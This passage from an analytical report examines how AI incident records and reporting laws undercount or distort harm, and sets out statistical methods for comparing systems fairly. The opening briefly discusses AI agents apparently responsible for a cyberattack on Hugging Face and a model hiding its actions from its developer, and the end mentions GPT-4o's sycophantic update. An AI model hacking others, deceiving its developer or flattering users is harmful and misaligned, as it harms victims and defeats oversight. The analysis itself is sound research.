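Both positions are understandable. Article 55 applies to models, but the definition of a serious incident refers to a system that leads to one of the listed outcomes. Nobody died in the attack on Hugging Face, so the case for reporting has to rest on harm to property, a breach of rights such as data protection, or disruption of infrastructure. The code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches includes cyberattacks, but its other example is the theft of model weights, which suggests its drafters were thinking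 mainly of attacks on the developer. If that category applies, OpenAI's report was due by 25 July, five days after the company found that its agents were probably responsible.

Under California's law, loss of control of a model is reportable only if it causes death or injury, which the attack did not. The clause on deception requires no injury, but it excludes tests designed to elicit that behaviour. A cybersecurity test is designed to elicit hacking, not deception, so the clause might still cover a model that also hid its actions from its developer. The developer would have to decide whether the deception had materially increased catastrophic risk, and would have an obvious reason to conclude that it had not.

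If OpenAI reported out of caution, the EU's record now contains an incident that a less cautious company might not have reported. One report is too few to show a pattern, but differences in legal advice could greatly affect the record when only a handful of companies have to report.

### A million reports about child abuse material

A legal record can become very large without measuring what its label suggests. For example, an older US law requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house, once they know about it. NCMEC separately counts the reports that have some connection with generative AI. It received about 4,700 of these in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than 1 million in 2025.

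Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports, which were about fifteen times as many as the year before, came from Amazon. The company had scanned data gathered from outside sources for known abuse material, and removed what it found before using the data to train AI models. Its reports counted as "AI-related" because the data was intended for AI training.

Scanning for known material compares files with a list of images that investigators have already identified. It can find copies of those images, but it will generally miss images newly generated by AI. Amazon's reports therefore document abuse material in training data, but they don't show how much material AI systems produced.

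The reports probably include many false alarms as well. Amazon told Bloomberg that it deliberately set a low threshold for a match, which produced a high proportion of false positives. A low threshold is sensible for cleaning training data, because deleting a harmless image does little harm. The law also punishes companies for failing to report but not for reporting too much. NCMEC said it could not act on Amazon's reports because they did not show where the material came from.

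The total does not show whether the other AI-related reports increased, because "the vast majority" could mean that Amazon filed 90% or 95% of the reports. If there were exactly 1 million reports in 2025 and Amazon filed 90% of them, the other companies filed 100,000, about 50% more than the 2024 total for all companies. If Amazon filed 95%, the others filed 50,000, about 25% fewer than the 2024 total.

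To measure AI-generated material, NCMEC would need to separate at least three kinds of report: images that an AI system produced, users' attempts to produce them, and existing images in training data. It would also need to account for improved detection, because the number of reports of the first two kinds depends on how thoroughly AI companies search their users' activity.

### What aviation and medicine can teach

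Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power. They argue that a system can be designed to help people learn from failures or to hold companies responsible for them, but rarely does both well. People who fear a fine have a reason not to report their own mistakes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists both early warning and accountability as aims, so regulators will have to deal with this conflict when they apply Article 73.

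The best-known voluntary system is the Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States. Pilots and other staff send reports to NASA, the space agency, because it does not regulate airlines. NASA removes the names, and the aviation regulator generally cannot use a report to punish the person who sent it. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975, and some contained safety information that was unavailable elsewhere.

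The US railway regulator set up a reporting system similar to the one in aviation, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Both systems offered confidentiality, so confidentiality alone cannot explain why the aviation system succeeded. Wei and Heim attribute much of that success to the aviation regulator's decision to involve the industry early. They doubt that AI developers would cooperate as readily, since the developers compete fiercely and already withhold technical details.

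In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. Physicians may not act as they said they would, but the result supports McGregor's concern, described in the first section, that companies avoid writing down failures that could later be used against them.

According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), engineers and other insiders can report violations anonymously through a whistleblower channel. Members of the public who file a complaint must give their identity and contact details, and they cannot use the complaint form to report breaches of duties by providers of general-purpose models. Someone harmed by a chatbot may therefore find it harder to report the problem than an employee of the company that built it.

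The best evidence for mandatory reporting comes from cybersecurity. A 2023 study by Kesari, which Wei and Heim cite, found that complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average when US states required companies to report data breaches to the state attorney general. The complaints came from consumers, so companies could not have caused the fall by reporting less. Kesari suggests that the duty to report deterred unsafe practices.

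The same study found that companies in states that exempted breaches of encrypted data did not report such breaches even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. California's exception for tests could create a similar problem, because a developer has some freedom in how it describes a test.

Incident records in aviation can be nearly complete. Wei and Heim, in the longer 2025 version of *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reaching the regulator's systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7%. Bird strikes are easier to notice than biased loan decisions, however, because they often leave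 a dent or a dead bird, while a biased refusal looks like any other.

Wei and Heim chose industries with well-developed reporting systems, so their review may have missed many systems that failed. They also did not compare the benefits of reporting with its costs. A large number of reports is weak evidence of safety. Two million reports show that aviation staff trust the system enough to use it, but not how many crashes it prevented.

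### How broad the duty should be

The first argument for narrow reporting duties is that broad ones burden companies. Wei and Heim note that 22 US federal agencies have at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements, some of which overlap. An AI company with users in every industry could face even more duplication. Reporting minor errors also takes staff time away from fixing serious ones.

Broad reporting duties can also make useful reports hard to find. A lawyer who notices a citation that an AI invented and deletes it before filing has had a near miss, and this may happen thousands of times a day. An authority that received a report of every such case would need software to find the few worth reading. Amazon's reports to NCMEC show how a single cautious company can dominate a record in this way.

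Publishing a detailed account of how an agent broke into a company could help someone repeat the attack. Wei and Heim distinguish such security incidents from safety incidents, where sharing information is essential for learning. The risk of repeat attacks is a reason to keep some details secret for a time, but an authority could still publish the number of reports, the kind of harm and the type of system involved.

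The main argument for broad reporting duties is that severe harms are too rare to learn from on their own. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported incidents caused major harm, and 82% caused none. Suppose AI agents had 1,000 incidents a year, 10 of which caused major harm. If better safety cut incidents of every severity by 30%, the expected number of major harms would fall from 10 to 7, a change that could easily be lost in random variation. The drop in total incidents, from 1,000 to about 700, would be clear.

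That advantage depends on people staying equally willing to report, because more near-miss reports could hide the improvement. But even one near miss can reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends that the United States combine mandatory disclosure of severe incidents with a voluntary, anonymised database modelled on aviation's. Companies would not have to report every minor error, but their staff would still have somewhere to describe near misses. The database would need protection from lawsuits and an operator that the industry trusts, and the railways' experience suggests that even this might not be enough. Mandatory disclosure would need clear thresholds, because the developer is the first to decide whether an incident is severe. An authority could check those decisions by inspecting a random sample of the cases that companies investigated and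 chose not to report.

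## How to compare systems when reporting is incomplete

None of the records of AI harm is complete, but some can still support a comparison between systems. This table summarises the main measures from the cases so far:

| Measure | What it catches | What it misses | Likely bias | Is exposure known? | Can it rank systems? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in news-based databases | Dramatic events that journalists cover | Slow, private and local harms | Too low overall, and tilted towards famous products | No | No |
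| Mandatory crash reports | Crashes that meet the legal criteria | Crashes that a manufacturer never hears about | Small for driverless taxis, but makes cars that transmit crash data look worse | Only if the company publishes its mileage | Waymo against human drivers, but not manufacturers against each other |
| Insurance claims | Harm that somebody blames on the insured driver | Crashes that were other people's fault | Uncertain, because willingness to claim may differ | Yes, for Waymo | Waymo against human drivers |
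| Medical device reports | Visible malfunctions and injuries | Wrong predictions that look like normal errors | Too low overall, with some false attributions | Rarely | No |
| Recalls | Faults that companies acknowledge | Faults that companies fix in routine updates | Too low, perhaps most of all for software | Number of devices, but not their use | By frequency of recalls, but not by harm |
| Court decisions on invented citations | Errors that a judge writes about | Errors that nobody notices | Too low | No | No |
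| User complaints | Harms that users notice and dislike | Harms that users enjoy or never notice | Silence lowers the count and false complaints raise it | Usually only to the developer | Groups of users within one system |
| Developers' searches of conversations | Signs of risk in the text | What happened to the user afterwards | Either direction, because small detector errors matter | Yes, to the developer | Only if every developer uses the same detector |
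| Posts about AI agents | Misbehaviour that users notice and publish | Failures that employees must keep confidential | Rises and falls with publicity | No | No |
| Controlled tests | Failures on the chosen tasks | Failures in ordinary use | Often too high, because testers choose hard cases | Yes | Yes, for those tasks |
| Legally required reports of serious AI incidents | Harms above a legal threshold | Everyday harms | Too low | No | No |

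In most of these cases, the record probably omits more harm than it includes, and the people who keep it don't know how much the system is used. A system also appears worse when people search harder for its failures, for example by fitting cars with equipment that transmits crash data or by reviewing an AI agent's old test runs.

The records differ most in how many false entries they contain. A judge can check whether a cited case exists, but Amazon's reports of child abuse material included many false alarms. Most records undercount harm, while tests built from difficult conversations overstate how often a chatbot fails in ordinary use. Waymo's comparison with human drivers is the strongest because it has a nearly complete crash count, published mileage and an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported. No chatbot record has equivalents of all three.

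Ranking companies by incident count can mislead because, as *Whose Risks Count?* warns, incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. The paper's data link OpenAI to more incidents than any company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, except Alphabet, but the paper mentions this only to show what its sample leaves out. Other collections cannot be used to compare companies at all. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, for example, did not code which company provided the system in each of its 1,331 incidents.

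Several statistical methods can get more out of incomplete records, but each depends on an assumption that may be false.

### Checking whether a ranking could reverse

The simplest method is to ask how different the recording probabilities would have to be for a ranking to be wrong. If the entries are genuine and the exposure figures are right, then:

ratio of recorded rates = ratio of harm rates × ratio of recording probabilities

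Ranking two systems by recorded rate puts them in the wrong order if the system with the higher recorded rate is also more likely to have its harms recorded, and the recording probabilities differ by a larger factor than the recorded rates. In the two-chatbot example from the first section, System A's recorded rate was 1.25 times System B's, but A's harms were 2.5 times as likely to be recorded. A's actual harm rate was therefore 1.25 / 2.5, or half, of B's.

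An analyst usually doesn't know the recording probabilities, but can still judge whether one could plausibly be 1.25 times the other. For two chatbots with different users and different amounts of press coverage, it clearly could, so that ranking is unreliable.

Waymo's lower rate of injury crashes easily passes the same check. Before any correction for unreported crashes, human drivers had 2.56 injury crashes per million miles and Waymo had 0.67, a ratio of 3.8. If police learn of about 68% of human drivers' injury crashes, Waymo would have to be reporting fewer than 18% of its own for its true rate to be higher than theirs. That is implausible, because Waymo must report its crashes by law and its cars have many sensors.

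The check can fail if the record contains false entries. If 21 of System A's 100 entries were false, removing them would lower its recorded rate to 0.079 per million conversations, just below B's 0.08, even if the two systems had the same recording probability. The difference between A and B could also be due to chance, because B has only 8 entries, and an expected count anywhere from about 3.5 to 16 could produce 8 in a given year.

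Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, suggest a different threshold called the E-value. It shows how strong a hidden difference between two groups would have to be to explain an observed ratio. For a ratio of 1.25, the E-value is:

1.25 + √(1.25 × 0.25) = 1.81

Suppose System A had more teenage users than System B. To explain the whole gap, being a teenager would have to be associated with both the choice of chatbot and the risk of harm by a factor of at least 1.81 (the E-value). But a 1.25-fold difference in how often harms are recorded would be enough to explain it. Quoting the E-value alone would therefore make the ranking look more secure than it is.

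### Following one system over time

Researchers can compare a system with its own past without knowing its recording probability, as long as that probability stays the same. If System A's recorded rate falls from 0.10 to 0.07 per million conversations, its harm rate has fallen by 30%, whether 1% or 50% of harms are recorded. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel out between two periods if the measurement method does not change.

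But a change in the recording probability can create a false trend. For example, the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' count of people killed by law enforcement officers rose by 39%, from 496 in 2009 to 689 in 2011, as the bureau made more use of web searches and news alerts to find cases. Banks, Couzens and Planty (2015) estimate in *Assessment of Coverage in the Arrest-Related Deaths Program* that the count included 69% of such deaths in 2011, compared with 49% over all eight years they studied.

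Changes in press interest can mislead in the same way. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (Kolomiiets, 2026) cites research showing that news attention per fatal aviation accident rose between 1996 and 2017, even though accidents became less frequent.

Abraham and colleagues propose correcting for public attention using Google Trends data on how often people search for a topic. They also model reporting delays to estimate when incidents happened. The search data could help if publicity has led people to report more incidents. However, a real increase in harm also makes people search more, so the correction could remove part of the increase the analyst is trying to measure.

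When developers change how they look for failures, a more reliable option is to run the old detector alongside the new one for a few months, which would show how much of any increase in detected failures comes from better detection.

If the probability of recording a harm changes by the same proportion for two systems, trends can also show which is improving faster, but not which is safer. A chatbot that goes from 10 harms per million conversations to 5 has improved more than one that stays at 2, but it is still more dangerous.

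### Estimating missing events from two lists

Capture–recapture uses the overlap between two lists to estimate how many events are missing from both. Ecologists use it to count animals by marking and releasing some, then checking how many in a later catch are marked.

Suppose one list of AI failures has 60 events, another has 40, and 12 appear on both. The second list contains 12 of the first list's 60 events, or 20%. If it also contains 20% of all events, its 40 entries imply a total of 200. The Chapman formula adjusts this for small numbers:

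(60 + 1) × (40 + 1) ÷ (12 + 1) − 1 ≈ 191

The two lists contain 88 different events between them, so about 103 would be missing from both. The estimated total of about 191 has a range of roughly 120 to 265 from chance alone.

The method assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is often untrue, because famous events tend to reach both lists. The same numbers could come from this set of events:

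| | All events | First list | Second list | Both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 20 | 14 | 10 | 7 |
| Obscure | 276 | 46 | 30 | 5 |
| Total | 296 | 60 | 40 | 12 |

The true total is 296, so the estimate of 191 is more than a third too low. The famous events create much of the overlap, which makes both lists look more complete than they are. Separate estimates for famous and obscure events would be more accurate, but the one for obscure events would depend on just 5 matches.

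Banks and colleagues used capture–recapture to estimate how many people US law enforcement officers killed. Over eight years, one federal list had 3,620 deaths and another had 3,385, with 1,681 on both. By their lower estimate, there were 7,427 deaths in total, 28% of which were on neither list. They note that the lists were not independent, partly because some states used the same reporting channels for both, and they adjusted for this.

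In *How many police homicides in the US?*, Ball and Lum say the estimate is probably still too low. They work with the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, which has compared lists of killings in several countries and usually found that deaths on one list were more likely to be on another. If the American lists overlapped in the same way as those in Colombia, the total would be about 10,000, with the middle half of the estimates between 7,931 and 13,965. Lists tend to favour well-known victims and killings that happen in daylight, in cities or in front of witnesses (Lum and Ball, 2015, *Estimating Undocumented Homicides with Two Lists and List Dependence*).

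HRDAG's *BJS Report on Arrest-Related Deaths* says the group generally uses three or more lists. Analysts can then estimate how strongly the lists depend on each other instead of assuming they are independent.

For AI incidents, extra lists help only if they have different sources. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both depend on the news, so a chatbot failure that goes viral will probably appear in both. The MIT tracker would add nothing as a third list, because it uses the AI Incident Database's entries. For a similar reason, Kolomiiets decided not to estimate how many accidents were missing after merging aviation records from 128 sources. The collections that could have served as separate lists were already in the merged data.

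Capture–recapture also misses events that had no chance of appearing on any list. It could use lists of court decisions from the legal research services Westlaw and Lexis to estimate how many decisions discuss invented citations, but not how many invented citations nobody noticed.

Errors in matching events can bias the result in the other direction. If an analyst fails to recognise 3 of the 12 shared events because the lists describe them differently, the estimate rises from 191 to 249. Aviation analysts can often match records by date and aircraft registration, but AI incidents rarely have identifiers as distinctive.

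A developer could avoid most of these problems by using a random sample of conversations as one of the lists. Suppose reviewers find 50 harmful conversations in the sample, and users had complained about 5 of them. Users then report about 10% of such harms, and the developer can use that figure as the recording probability in the reversal check. With so few matches, the true share could be between about 3% and 22%, so a useful estimate would need a larger sample.

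### Comparing the mix of complaints

Drug regulators often receive reports of side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. They can use the reporting odds ratio to check whether a side effect makes up an unusually large share of one drug's reports.

The same calculation works for chatbots. Suppose System C receives 400 complaints, of which 40 concern self-harm, and System D receives 50, of which 15 concern self-harm. The odds that a complaint concerns self-harm are 40 to 360 for C and 15 to 35 for D:

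(15 ÷ 35) ÷ (40 ÷ 360) = 3.9

Allowing for chance, the ratio is plausibly between about 1.9 and 7.7, so the difference in the mix of complaints is probably real. An outsider can calculate the ratio without any usage figures, whereas aggregated individual reporting requires knowing who uses the system. The ratio also stays the same if D's users are less inclined to complain in general.

D's high ratio does not show that D causes more self-harm. C has 40 self-harm complaints and D has 15, so if both systems have the same number of users, C has nearly three times as many per user. D's ratio is high partly because its users have few other complaints. If some customers were then charged twice and D received another 100 complaints about billing, its ratio would fall to exactly 1, although nothing about self-harm had changed.

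The reporting odds ratio equals the ratio of harm rates only if the systems have the same rate of other problems and any difference in users' willingness to complain applies equally to self-harm and other problems. A widely reported lawsuit over a suicide could break the second condition by prompting more complaints about self-harm from one company's users. The ratio is therefore best used to decide which complaints to investigate first.

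### Setting limits on the true rate

An analyst who can't estimate the probability that an incident is recorded can instead choose a plausible range for it and calculate the harm rates that range allows. The economist Charles Manski developed this approach, and Srivastava and Sah recommend it for incident databases. The resulting range of harm rates is wider when a larger share of incidents may have gone unreported.

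For the two chatbots from the first section, the results would be:

| Harms per million conversations | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| If each record catches between 2% and 10% | 1.0 to 5.0 | 0.8 to 4.0 |
| If audits narrow this to 4–6% for A and 1.5–2.5% for B | 1.7 to 2.5 | 3.2 to 5.3 |

With the wide range, the limits overlap almost completely, so the analyst should not rank the systems. With the narrower ranges, B is worse even if A's rate is at its upper limit and B's is at its lower one. Imprecise ranges can therefore settle the question, provided they contain the true share of harms that each record caught. If B's record caught only 1% of harms, its rate would be 8 per million, outside both sets of limits.

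Assumptions about missing reports can change an estimate substantially, as in the American count of police killings. Banks and colleagues estimated 7,427 deaths by assuming that agencies that sent no reports had none, and 9,937 by assuming that those agencies had deaths at a similar rate to the others. Neither figure is an absolute limit, because the agencies that sent no reports could have had higher rates than the rest. Both figures also depend on the overlap between the two lists, so Ball and Lum's criticism applies to both.

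Bounds can also show how much a result depends on doubtful labels. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, 113 of the 487 records have a debatable label for the AI system's role, such as whether the agent itself acted. Under the original labels, 33% of the records in which the agent acted involve realized harm. Reassigning the debatable records in every possible way gives a range of 27% to 42%. This range accounts for labelling mistakes but not unpublished failures, so it does not bound how often agents cause harm.

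### An index that combines different records

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines several kinds of record in the hope of finding an AI equivalent of road deaths per mile. Its incident index averages four series:

- generative AI incidents in the AI Incident Database
- OpenAI's disclosures, including notices from users and content that it moderated
- Anthropic's disclosures, including accounts that it banned
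- lawsuits over generative AI

Both companies' series also include their reports of child sexual abuse material. The usage index averages the numbers of Gemini and ChatGPT users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and businesses' spending on AI models, which counts twice. Each series starts at 1 in 2023.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of usage appear to have fallen by just over 80%.

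If the usage index is right, worse recording could explain the whole fall in the ratio only if the average chance of counting an incident had dropped to a fifth of its 2023 level. But this result depends heavily on the index. If relevant use had instead grown sixfold, as the number of weekly ChatGPT users did between January 2024 and December 2025, the ratio would have fallen by only 37%, and a 37% drop in that chance could explain the whole fall.

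Business spending grew 25-fold, which raises the usage index, although the researchers say most of the incidents involve consumers. The best-matched measures of incidents and usage are OpenAI's moderation figures and messages to ChatGPT. From 2024 to 2025, the moderation figures grew 5.1-fold and messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth.

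The researchers tested the index by leaving out one or two series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the other, which excluded the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits and so used only the companies' disclosures. The researchers attribute this rise partly to missing data. Anthropic, for instance, made no child abuse reports in 2023 and has no figure for banned accounts that year, so its series has no 2023 baseline. The missing data is a good reason to distrust the rise, but it also means the companies' disclosures provide little independent support for the overall result.

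The published figures also don't fit a simple average. Removing one of four positive numbers can raise their average by at most a third, so leaving out the AI Incident Database could raise the incident index from 3.77 to at most 5.03, but the paper gives 5.94. The calculation must therefore include another step, perhaps to deal with the missing years.

The incident index has the biases mentioned in the first section, which come from media attention, companies' detection efforts and the legal market. The researchers also acknowledge that the companies' figures combine harms with attempts the companies stopped, that several notices to OpenAI may be about the same event, and that a lawsuit is only an allegation.

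They argue that including prevented harms and duplicates makes their result conservative, because it inflates the incident index. This is true only if these extra entries grew faster than real incidents. If the extra entries inflated every year's count by the same proportion, the trend would not change. The growing underreporting they suspect in the AI Incident Database would make AI seem to improve faster than it did.

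Leaving out one series at a time can't reveal a bias they all share. Businesses have reputational reasons to keep AI failures private, so a growing number of those failures could be missing from the news, the courts and developers' disclosures.

The researchers call their finding "directional but not definitive", which is reasonable because it depends on only three yearly figures. It is some evidence that recorded incidents grew more slowly than use, but not that AI became 80% safer. The index also does not measure severity, and it cannot rank companies because setting every series to 1 in 2023 removes any difference in their starting levels.

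### What to settle before comparing

A fair comparison needs rules, including the unit of measurement, that are set before anyone sees the results. In the invented example of two sepsis programs, Device A looked 25 times safer than the other program per output but twice as dangerous per patient. A company that could choose the unit afterwards would choose the one that made its product look better.

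For two chatbots' responses to users at risk of self-harm, the rules might be:

| What to state | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | The chatbot encourages self-harm or explains how to do it |
| Severity threshold | Two clinicians agree that the answer would increase the danger to the user |
| Exposure | Conversations in which a user mentions wanting to hurt themselves |
| Observation effort | Clinicians read a random sample of 5,000 such conversations from each chatbot, without knowing which chatbot wrote the answers |
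| Time window | Conversations from 1 January to 31 March |
| Version of the system | The default model and its instructions on 1 January, with a separate count after any update |

Mengesha and colleagues' four-part question fixes the event, the exposure and the time window. It does not separately specify observation effort, which explains many of the misleading differences in the cases above. Even if two companies use the same number of reviewers, both need to find the relevant conversations with the same detector and check a sample of those it did not flag. Otherwise, one company's figures could leave out its most difficult conversations. If the companies also want to estimate how common these conversations are, they need to know the detector's error rates to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction.

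The time window matters most when reports arrive late. A comparison of lawsuits, for example, should allow the same delay for each system, perhaps by counting only suits that families file within a year of a death. Otherwise, the system with more recent deaths would look safer because fewer families had had time to sue.

The version matters because developers often change a chatbot without changing its name. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic update to GPT-4o within a week, so a three-month average could have hidden the problem almost completely. A separate count for each version would have shown it, as long as the sample included enough conversations from that week.
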